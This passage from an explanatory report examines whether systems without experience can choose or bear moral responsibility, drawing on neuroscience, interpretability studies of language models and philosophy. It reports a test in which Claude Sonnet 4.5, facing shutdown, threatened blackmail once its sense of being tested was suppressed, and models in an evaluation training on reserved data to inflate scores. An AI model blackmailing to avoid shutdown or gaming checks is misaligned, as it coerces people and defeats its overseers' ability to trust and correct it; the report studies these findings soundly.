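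Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a weak, constant push from the instruction to move at some point, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is random noise and *c* sets its size. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. Without noise, *x* would level off at *I*/*k*, which is below the threshold, so a random fluctuation determines exactly when the movement happens.

Libet lined up his averages on the moment of movement, and this alignment can itself produce a rise. A river's average level over the days before each of its floods will rise towards the flood even if the river was only fluctuating. Averaging the model's activity backwards from each threshold crossing also produces a gradual build-up, resembling the readiness potential. To test the model, Schurger and colleagues used unpredictable clicks to interrupt people who were waiting to move spontaneously,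 and asked them to respond at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a slow voltage drift of the same kind, as the model predicts if those people already happened to be near the threshold.

If the model is correct, the brain commits to the movement at a time much closer to the one people report, and the early part of the readiness potential is not an unconscious decision. This removes a reason to think that awareness comes too late to cause the movement, but it doesn't show that awareness does cause it.

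Libet's participants were also picking, in the sense used earlier, because nothing favoured moving at one moment over moving half a second later. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared picking with choosing in *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019). They showed 18 participants pairs of non-profit organisations. In some trials, a button press could help send $1,000 to the participant's preferred organisation. In others, both organisations would get $500 whichever button the participant pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary presses but not before the ones that mattered. Failing to find a signal in 18 people is weaker evidence than finding one, but the result is good grounds for not applying Libet's findings to decisions that people make for reasons.

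### Deciding without attention

A different line of research seemed to show that people weigh reasons better unconsciously. In *On Making the Right Choice* (2006), the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues described four imaginary cars, the best with 75% favourable attributes and the worst with 25%. Some participants then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others solved anagrams meant to keep them from consciously thinking about the cars. When each car had 12 attributes, the people who had solved anagrams chose the best car more often. Those who had thought about the cars did no better than chance.

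Other laboratories had mixed results. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 people under the conditions most favourable to the effect and found no advantage for distraction. Their paper, also titled *On Making the Right Choice*, included an analysis of earlier studies, which showed that the positive results came from small samples.

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), had already argued that many such claims rest on poor measures of what people are aware of. One influential experiment, by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, used four decks of cards, two of which lost money over time. Participants began to favour the better decks before they could explain, in answer to broad questions, why those decks were better. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more specific questions in 2004, participants who were choosing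 well could usually report knowledge that justified their choices. (People can also misreport their own reasons, which matters for explanations.)

These studies are about access consciousness. They suggest that good decisions usually draw on information that people can report. They don't test whether the information has to be felt, because a zombie would give the same answers to Maia and McClelland's questions as its human double.

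### Blindsight and sleepwalking

Blindsight looks like a better way to separate experience from control, since patients respond to things they say they cannot see. In *Intact Navigation Skills after Bilateral Loss of Striate Cortex* (2008), Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues studied TN, a man whose two strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He walked along a corridor without his stick and avoided every obstacle in it.

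TN's steering is weak evidence of unconscious choosing, because it is more like a heat-seeking missile's than like a diner's comparison of two dishes. Block pointed out that blindsight patients lack access consciousness too. It also isn't certain that they lack experience. Ian Phillips argued in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that they may have faint and unusual visual experiences which they are reluctant to describe as seeing.

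The Canadian case *R v Parks* involved much more complex behaviour. One night in 1987, Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station. Experts testified that he had been sleepwalking, and a jury acquitted him. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal on the ground that he had not acted voluntarily.

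The verdict doesn't depend on whether Parks was having experiences, although the case seems to support a consciousness requirement because the court treated his goal-like behaviour as involuntary. If he had been vividly dreaming that he was fighting off a burglar, he still wouldn't have chosen to attack his mother-in-law. He lacked an accurate grasp of where he was and what he was doing that the rest of his mind could have used to stop him. Brain imaging also suggests that a sleepwalker loses more than experience. *SPECT during Sleepwalking* (Bassetti et al., 2000) reports that one patient scanned during an episode had lower blood flow than awake people in frontal and parietal regions that support planning and attention.

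Even a clear case of unconscious choosing in a person would reveal little about a system with no experience at all, because the person's goals, concepts and habits developed over years of conscious life. A pianist may play the right notes without attending to them, but she learned the piece by attending to it. A defender of the connection principle can also accept that a person's unconscious processes are about things, because the person could become conscious of their contents.

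### An organism without a brain

Slime moulds avoid this problem, if we assume that they have no experience. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that spreads over surfaces in search of food and shuns light. In *Irrational Decision-Making in an Amoeboid Organism* (2011), Latty and Beekman offered it foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit, so it had to balance nourishment against exposure. Its preferences formed a consistent ranking when it had two options, but adding a third changed them, much as the inferior camera changed the shares of the other two. Latty and Beekman concluded that it values each option by comparison with the others available.

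In *Decision-Making without a Brain* (2016), Reid and colleagues let the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* explore in two directions, one richer in food than the other. It sampled both and tended to continue in the direction where it had found more food. Its behaviour reflected both how often it had found food and how much.

These results show that an organism can compare options without a brain, but the comparison may not involve evaluating them in the sense that matters for choosing. Parts of a slime mould's single cell pulse faster when they touch better food, and the cell's contents tend to flow towards them. The options might simply compete for the cell's contents, as channels compete for a stream's water. Or the pulsing might be a signal of food quality that the rest of the cell responds to. Researchers could try to tell which is happening by making one part of the cell pulse faster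 where there was no food. If the slime mould moved there, it would have acted on a wrong signal, as a chess engine does when it overrates a position.

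## What studies of current AI systems show

Researchers who have a copy of a language model can read and change every number in it. They can plant a false signal while keeping the input text the same, and see whether the output follows the signal. This is much easier than the equivalent experiment on a slime mould, which would involve making one part of it pulse where there is no food. Several groups ran such experiments on language models in 2026.

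### Editing a model's internal states

A language model holds a long list of numbers, called its *activity*, for each fragment of text, or token. A series of layers updates these numbers in turn, and the last layer's activity determines the probabilities for the next token.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports experiments on Claude, the company's own model. They rely on a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some later point. The accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines the lens by

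*J*(*l*) = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)]

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activity at layer *l* and token *t*. The derivative measures how much a small change there would alter the last layer's activity at the same token or a later one, *t*′. E is the average over positions and a thousand sample texts. Averaging separates the patterns that generally lead to a word from those that lead to it only because of something particular to one text. Anthropic calls the patterns, taken together, the *J-space*.

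In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before Claude answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby", Claude answered rugby. So the model had settled on a sport before it answered, and the answer depended on that internal state. But nothing in the request favoured one sport over another, so this is at most evidence of picking, not of choosing for a reason.

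In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. So the model, unlike a stream, has an internal state that can be wrong, and its output depends on that state.

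Anthropic's swaps change one representation inside the model without changing the message, which the shop could not do when it tested its refund agent for causal control. They also show that the same information can control some outputs and not others. When Claude was given a Spanish passage and its representation of "Spanish" was swapped for "French", it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. With the same swap, when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

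When the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Anthropic concludes that one can now distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones. If so, the refund agent might reject a claim on day 45 automatically and rule on a cracked kettle deliberately. Here "deliberately" means only that the relevant information passed through the J-space, not that the model compared the remedies.

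An experiment with higher stakes comes closer to showing a choice. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. The model never used blackmail. While it read the emails, its J-space contained "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns related to being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The emails were the same, so representing the situation as staged affected what the model did. This doesn't show that the model weighed blackmail and rejected it, since the word "blackmail" might become active in any system reading those emails.

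These are a company's findings about its own product, though Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of them on a model with public parameters. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Planning a line of verse

Rhyme provides a simple test of whether a model prepares for a word it has not yet produced. Anthropic reports that when Claude begins the second line of a couplet, its planned rhyme word is already in the J-space, and that replacing that word with another changes the whole line.

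Other models may do this less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to predict the rhyme word of a couplet's second line from the model's activity at the line break. This worked well in the largest models. Then they replaced that activity with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme, but in every other model hardly any did. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, although their activity at the line break also contained information about the rhyme. A probe can therefore find a "plan" that has almost no effect on what the model does.

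Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if an internal representation both causes it to produce a particular word and shapes the words that lead up to it. In their simplest example, "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to produce "accountant" needs "an" first. Among Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, only the largest used "an" reliably, and the two smallest always used "a". Suppressing the representation of "accountant" made the correct "an" less likely, and making it five times as strong improved the answers of models that had got them wrong. With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

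By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found planning in all 23 open models they tested, starting at one billion parameters. To steer a model towards a different rhyme, they calculated the average difference in its activity between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added that difference at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word, well before the rhyme. The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the ending again. It returned to the intended rhyme more often than by chance.

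These results conflict less than they seem to. Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, which determines the rhyme. At the line break it had a marked effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui also singled out Gemma3 27B. A model can also favour phrases that suit a rhyme without representing a particular word in advance, which Hanna and Ameisen's test requires.

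Whether a model chooses depends less on whether it planned a word than on whether it had an alternative. The best evidence of an alternative comes from an earlier Anthropic experiment, from 2025, which Maar and colleagues describe. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the patterns for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". So the model had two candidates, and the second could replace the first. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model.

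Training can also produce the kind of look-ahead familiar from games. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues found evidence of it in a chess-playing neural network. Programmers write the search in a conventional chess engine, whereas this network learned to look ahead.

### Stable preferences

A person's *stated* preferences are what they say they would choose, and their *revealed* preferences are what their choices imply. The two can differ, as when a shopper who says she cares about free-range eggs always buys the cheapest. Similarly, a shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds could ask the agent which remedy is best for a late parcel, or it could look at the agent's past rulings. The model produces both as text, but only the rulings determine what the shop pays out.

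*Utility Engineering* (2025) elicited preferences from language models and used them to compute utilities, or numerical values. One test was whether a model values a gamble at its expected utility. The paper concludes that the models have coherent value systems, which emerged in training and go "beyond simply parroting training biases".

A model can give coherent answers without evaluating the outcomes it is offered. If an experimenter always lists pairs of outcomes in alphabetical order and the model always picks the first, its answers will form a perfect ranking, with no cycles and no violations of property α. The experimenter therefore has to ask each question in both orders, and even then the average can mislead. A model that picks *A* 90% of the time when *A* comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second has an average of 60%. A model that picks *A* 60% of the time in either position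 has the same average, but only this second model prefers *A* in both orders. Answers can also depend on wording, and an experimenter can never try every wording.

A questionnaire is also a test, and Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail scenario depended partly on signs that the situation was staged. Answers about imaginary outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does when it controls a payment system. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, add that any behaviour is consistent with more than one set of preferences. People can use their shared bodies and upbringing to guess at one another's preferences, but they can't do this with a language model. An orderly set of answers might reflect how the model evaluates outcomes, or what its training texts suggest a sensible person would answer. A ranking derived from such answers would be better evidence of evaluation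 if it also predicted the agent's rulings.

### Pursuing a goal

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, and the systems work out the steps. For example, a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go, and the taxi finds the route. When the goal is open-ended, as it is in research, the system has a lot to work out.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently models choose experiments in AI research. It has eight tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and predicting human preferences. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

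A model's multiplier compares how much computing an expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months.

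Jaffe and Sherburn ran versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method, so a model could not use it to check its progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. In almost every run, the model built its own test, often from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Continuing to steer towards a target without direct feedback is the kind of robustness that Flint's definition of an optimising system requires. But a model may steer towards something its users did not intend. Among the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn rejected for breaking the rules, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results, which raises the score without solving the problem.

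The multiplier depends only on scores and hours, so it doesn't show how a model arrived at its experiments. Someone who ran a ready-made list of good experiments in order would get the same multiplier as someone who weighed each one. Jaffe and Sherburn made the tasks new and kept them secret, which rules out copying a known solution. But a model could still have learned which experiment usually comes next in research of this kind. By Drescher's distinction, such a model would be a very good situation-action machine.

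Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. On their measure, always guessing the previous score gives an error of 0.608, and random variation between runs puts the lowest achievable error at about 0.211. Models have closed about half of that gap. They can therefore estimate what an option will lead to, as a choice machine must, but the test did not establish that these estimates determine which experiments they propose. Opus 5.0 also did better the more text it generated while thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made it keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before a run, along with the conditions under which it would abandon the run. This looks like deliberation, if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

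The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for improvement.

Some researchers think that behaviour alone could not settle the matter. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, point out that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it transforms information. When a language model's parameters stay fixed after training, the result of each experiment still joins the text that the model reads next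 and changes how it responds from then on. Whether the model meets the condition depends on whether that text counts as part of the system or as input to it. The condition also seems to be about learning more than choosing, since a person could choose a lunch without learning anything from it.

### Testing the assumption of no experience

All this evidence concerns how a system uses information, but the question of this report also assumes that the system feels nothing. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues developed a method for assessing that assumption, which starts from scientific theories that explain consciousness by the way a brain processes information. Each theory implies that a conscious system will have certain features, called *indicators*, such as a limited store of information that many processes share. Researchers then check which indicators an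 AI system has. The more it has, the stronger the case that it is conscious, at least for someone who finds the theories plausible.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the neural version of global workspace theory, applied it to Claude at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they conclude that Claude has many of the indicators of one. Information in the J-space is widely available to the rest of the model, as the theory requires of a conscious workspace. They also see early signs of self-monitoring, since words such as "damn" become active in the J-space when the model fails to suppress a thought as instructed.

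One test was based on experiments on human self-control. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either France or a different country. Removing the early J-space pattern for "France" had little effect when Claude had to name France, but when it had to name another country, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Similarly, people need more control to hold back an obvious answer than to give it.

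Dehaene and Naccache also list what is missing or uncertain in Claude. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, but the evidence for this in Claude is incomplete. The brain's workspace sustains itself through signals that loop back, whereas a language model passes information forward through its layers once per token. Claude has no body that could produce pleasure or pain, and a conversation leaves no lasting change in its parameters.

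The indicator method has a more basic limit, because the theories behind it explain consciousness by function. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it in the workspace, and expect the supposed further question about felt experience to disappear. Anyone who thinks, with Searle, that the right functions are not enough will find the indicators irrelevant. Anthropic claims evidence only of access consciousness, and doubts that any experiment could settle whether Claude feels anything. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to ascribe phenomenal consciousness to AI agents, but add that very little is understood about it.

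Claude's descriptions of its own experience cannot settle whether it is conscious. When researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude's account of what it is like to be Claude became flat and mechanical. Its description of an imagined person's experience changed in the same way, so the J-space seems to support a less mechanical style of writing about experience, whoever the subject is.

Language models are poor examples of non-conscious choosers, because a workspace in such a model counts as evidence that it chooses but also, on Dehaene and Naccache's theory, that it is conscious. A chess engine is a safer example, because it compares possible moves without anything resembling a workspace.

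### How far current models meet the conditions

None of these studies examined the inside of a model while it ruled on something like a refund. A shop that used an open model could give the agent a claim for a cracked kettle, replace "cracked" with "intact" inside the model, and see whether the ruling changed. Doing the same with the expected delivery time of a replacement would test whether the agent's estimate of an option affects the ruling, as well as its picture of the situation. The table assesses language models without that evidence.

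| Condition | Status | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states that represent the situation and can be wrong | Met | Little, at least for concepts that a single word expresses |
| Several options represented before the model settles on one | Partly met | Cases beyond a few couplets |
| Predictions of what each option would lead to | Partly met | Proof that the predictions decide what the model does |
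| Evaluation of the options controls the output | Partly met | Swaps that alter the value of an option, with the situation unchanged |
| Stable preferences | Partly met | A ranking that survives changes of order and wording and predicts actions with consequences |
| Flexible pursuit of a goal | Met for goals that people set | A way to tell the intended goal from a high score |
| Revising one's own ultimate goals | Untested in these studies | An experiment that separates revising a goal from following a new instruction |
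| Absence of felt experience | Assumed | A test that supporters of rival theories would accept |

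## Whether a non-conscious system can be responsible

Suppose the missing experiments showed that the refund agent compares the remedies before it rules, and that the comparison determines the ruling. The agent would then be choosing, unless choosing requires experience. Whether it would also be responsible for wrongly refusing a customer's claim depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

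### Kinds of responsibility

A storm can be responsible for a flooded cellar only in the sense that it caused the flood. Moral responsibility involves more than causation. The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1996 that it has two "faces", attributability and accountability, and David Shoemaker later added answerability. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, sets out Shoemaker's division alongside causal responsibility and legal liability.

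Suppose a human clerk at the shop refuses a claim because she dislikes the customer's accent.

- Causal responsibility: her refusal is the reason the customer has no refund.
- Attributability: the refusal expresses her attitudes, so it reveals something about her.
- Answerability: the customer can ask her to justify it, and she understands what would count as a justification.
- Accountability: it is fair to blame or discipline her.

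Someone can be legally liable without meeting any of the moral conditions for responsibility. The shop's owner might have to compensate the customer even if the owner did not know about the refusal. Philosophers also disagree about how separate the moral kinds of responsibility are. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which offers a notation for mapping who is responsible for an accident, treats accountability as attributability plus a failure to meet a moral duty.

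Choosing is enough for causal responsibility and for a thin kind of attributability. When a toddler reaches for the red cup, the choice is the toddler's own and shows which cup the toddler prefers. Watson's attributability requires more, because it concerns what an agent stands for, and a liking for red reveals little about that. The toddler also can't justify the choice or fairly be blamed for a bad one. So a system could choose without being answerable or accountable for anything.

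Accountability doesn't always require a choice, either. People blame a friend who forgets their birthday, though nobody chooses to forget. King and Carruthers (2022) point out in *Responsibility and Consciousness* that the blame often can't be traced to an earlier choice. If the friend should have put the date in her calendar, she may have forgotten to do that too. So it is doubtful that people are responsible only for their choices and what follows from them, and a proof that AI systems can't choose would not show that they can't be responsible.

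### No feeling, no moral reasons

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a system without sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, cannot be morally responsible. Her argument has four premises:

1. Algorithms feel nothing.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is not a moral agent, and so is not morally responsible.

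Véliz admits that she can't prove the first premise, but says the same is true of the claim that rocks feel nothing. For the second, she argues that the "values" of an unfeeling system would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. The third relies on the idea that a reason is something that matters to the person who acts on it. A robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Véliz also imagines a zombie standing on a woman's foot. The woman says that it hurts and the zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. The fourth premise reflects the view that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

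Some of her examples show only that certain algorithms are inflexible. She describes advertising systems that find poor people and sell them nearly worthless degrees, and can't ask whether they should. She also says that one can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons. This is true of the advertising systems, but the refund agent might well change its ruling if a customer explained that the cracked kettle had scalded her. If inflexibility were the whole problem, better engineering could solve it, so the argument depends on the second premise.

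That premise also rules out Artemis, Mogensen's imaginary agent who judges accurately what is worth doing but never feels pleasure or pain. Suppose Artemis gives up her holiday to look after a sick neighbour because she judges that his need matters more. It is hard to see what more valuing his health would require. Artemis is conscious, though, so she is a counterexample to the claim that valuing requires pleasure and pain, but not to the claim that it requires some kind of experience.

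### Blaming something that feels nothing

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma says that moral agency requires the capacities to choose freely what one does and to know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma acknowledges that consciousness is not on this list, but thinks that every item presupposes it. He adds that praise, blame and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

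Blaming a machine could be pointless even if it knew right from wrong perfectly. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, supports Himma's view with an example. Someone you blame agrees that she acted wrongly and promises to do better, but feels no shame at all. Bernáth thinks you would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since explaining why her action was unacceptable would have been enough. He concludes that the aim of blame is to produce painful moral feelings.

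But a large part of holding someone responsible is explaining to her why her action was unacceptable and hearing her accept it. The woman in Bernáth's example has answered for what she did. So the example supports Himma's claim about accountability but suggests that answerability may not require feeling.

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, takes up the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that our practice of holding one another responsible rests on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Madva imagines a man, Zed, who has brief spells without conscious experience but behaves as usual during them. Zed tearfully tells you how sorry he is. If you later learned that he had been in one of these spells, you might want to repeat the conversation, and Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all. The example is convincing about friends, who care what the other person feels, but a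 customer at a refund desk wants her money and an honest reason, and may not care whether anyone feels remorse.

Punishment might also deter a machine that responds to incentives. But *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) points out that engineers can make a system respond to incentives and can just as easily stop it doing so, or delete its memory of the penalty. A shop that wants better rulings from its agent could change the agent more directly than by penalising it.

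### Semler's replies

Semler argues that a being without experience could have the capacities that moral agency requires. She lists these as intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. Pain is a harder case, because part of the concept is what pain feels like. But Semler argues that people use a different part of the concept when they think about someone else's pain. A being without experience could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes people's behaviour. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

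She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. For example, if Aleks can go home by a quick route where he would injure a bystander or a slower one where he would injure nobody, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and change his plans accordingly. Feelings help people do this but can also mislead them, and people sometimes reason well without feelings. On this account, Véliz's zombie acts for a moral reason if it steps off the foot because it believes that hurting people is wrong and wants to avoid doing wrong.

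Semler borrows the philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities involved in understanding. Suppose a shop owes a customer a refund because it sold her an unsafe kettle. Someone who understands why can follow the explanation, put it in their own words, and work out what the shop owes a customer whose iron gives her a shock. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. Véliz cites psychopaths as people who are intelligent but can't appreciate moral reasons, which might suggest that understanding also requires sharing other people's emotions. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they aren't moral agents, the cause may be their other problems with governing themselves.

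Semler's replies are weakest on whether a being with no experience at all could understand morality. She points out that people recognise that making an octopus suffer is wrong, although they can't imagine its suffering. But they do know what their own suffering is like, and Véliz says only that a moral agent needs some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, since no being with moral understanding but without experience exists. She therefore asks her opponents to explain why experience should be necessary.

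Whether a non-conscious system can understand why hurting people is wrong may depend on why pain is bad. If hurting people is wrong because they want the pain to stop, a system without experience can grasp the whole reason. If it is wrong because of how pain feels, the system knows that there is a reason but doesn't fully understand it. It could still act correctly, much as a person can avoid giving a friend a food that a doctor has warned against without knowing what the food would do.

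Semler also accepts that her argument won't persuade people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as Strawson did. She thinks a being without experience could deserve praise for helping a stranger even if praising it to make it happy would be pointless. For a Strawsonian, what someone deserves can't be separated from such responses in this way.

### Awareness of what makes an act wrong

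People often excuse someone who didn't know what they were doing, which suggests that awareness matters more than feeling. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. Caruso explains in *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility, then People are Less Responsible* (2015) that, for Levy, consciousness integrates information. An unconscious attitude produces rigid behaviour because the person cannot check it against everything else they believe and want. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, this view implies that someone who acts on an unconscious sexist attitude isn't to blame for doing so.

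Levy means access consciousness. He argues that phenomenal consciousness is unnecessary, because a zombie could deliberate and control its actions as well as any human. Madva objects that this assumes what it is meant to prove, since Zed may be unable to apologise during his spells. But if Levy is right, a system without experience could meet his condition. The swaps in Claude's J-space, described in the previous section, are evidence that some information in a language model is widely available in roughly the sense Levy means. The experiments did not test whether the model checks its next action against its other commitments.

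King and Carruthers think that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it. They discuss Levy's example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Levy says she isn't responsible for forgetting because, although the knowledge influences her, she can't easily bring it to mind. King and Carruthers reply that memories compete for attention, and that the brain unconsciously assesses how relevant each one is to the person's goals and values. She may have forgotten the date because she didn't care enough about it, and if so, her husband has reason to blame her. If she had been overwhelmed by important work, he would have less reason.

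On their view, sleepwalkers escape blame because sleep shuts down the systems they use to evaluate and decide, so their actions reflect none of their values. Consciousness still makes a difference because it lets more of a person's beliefs and values influence what they do. A hurried interviewer whose unnoticed bias leads her to reject a black candidate is to blame, but less so than one who thinks it over and rejects him because he is black.

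These examples all involve unconscious processes in people who are otherwise conscious. Madva separates the conditions for being responsible for a particular act from the conditions for being an agent who can be responsible at all. King and Carruthers's examples concern particular acts, so they don't show that an agent with no conscious life could be responsible. But King and Carruthers explain responsibility by whether an act draws on the agent's values, and that explanation could apply to a non-conscious agent if it had values. It doesn't apply to the loan-scoring model, which has no values for a refusal to reflect.

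### Holding machines responsible because it works

Another route to responsible machines starts from the benefits of holding people responsible. Bernáth calls it the *Extension Argument*, and finds full versions of it in the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. He reconstructs it like this:

1. Highly developed unconscious agents and human beings do not differ in any deep way that matters to moral responsibility.
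2. If they don't, whether we hold either of them responsible should depend on the consequences.
3. Holding unconscious agents responsible could turn out to have good consequences overall.
4. If holding a kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, beings of that kind are responsible.

Hage's argument suggests that unconscious agents could turn out to be morally responsible. He argues that physical causes explain behaviour on their own. If felt experience makes no difference to what people do, he thinks, it can't be what makes them responsible. He also imagines a program that knows it might be held responsible and takes this into account when it acts.

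Bernáth's main objection is that the premises are in tension. The first uses science to override the widely shared moral conviction that consciousness matters to responsibility, while the second and fourth rely on more controversial moral convictions. A supporter could reply that we should trust moral convictions unless science refutes them. But then the scientific case against consciousness would have to be very strong, and Bernáth thinks it isn't. Explanations in physics no more require experience to exist than to have effects, so Hage's reasoning would also suggest that experience doesn't exist. Without pleasure and pain, it is hard to say what would make consequences good or bad.

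This is a good reply to Hage, but someone could defend the first premise on Semler's grounds, without claiming that experience has no effects. The fourth premise is a more serious weakness. When people ask whether a driver was responsible for a crash, they want to know what the driver knew and did, not what blaming the driver would achieve. Bernáth also doubts that anyone could estimate the consequences of such a large change in moral practice, since philosophers disagree about whether holding *people* responsible does more good than harm.

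None of this shows that unconscious agents can't be responsible, and Bernáth suggests a Strawsonian argument that those who think they can be could use instead. If people came to blame machines spontaneously, that practice might make the machines responsible, though people might be unable to do this without thinking of the machines as conscious. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also treats accountability as a standing that people confer on one another rather than a capacity that a system has or lacks, but holds that it cannot pass to machines.

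### Accountable sources and companies

In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. According to Véliz, they call an agent accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. They require an agent to interact with its environment, act without constant direction, and adapt. An artificial agent that handles refunds might qualify, so they could call it accountable for a wrongful refusal without claiming it meant harm.

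Véliz replies that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. The dispute is partly about words, because Floridi and Sanders's "accountability" is much weaker than Shoemaker's. Their idea is still useful, because a shop can discover that its agent is the source of a series of bad rulings, and correct or withdraw it, without deciding whether it deserves blame. But "accountability" is a misleading word for this, since most people expect an accountable party to answer for what it did.

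Companies seem a better precedent. People blame a company for polluting a river, and some philosophers, including Christian List, think that companies are agents in their own right. A company has no experiences beyond those of its members. So if companies can be accountable, an accountable agent does not need experiences of its own.

The objection is that companies contain conscious people. When a court fines a company, directors may feel ashamed and shareholders lose money. When a journalist asks why the company polluted the river, a person considers the question. Semler accepts that the example of companies therefore doesn't settle whether a non-conscious system can be responsible, and she doesn't rest her argument on it.

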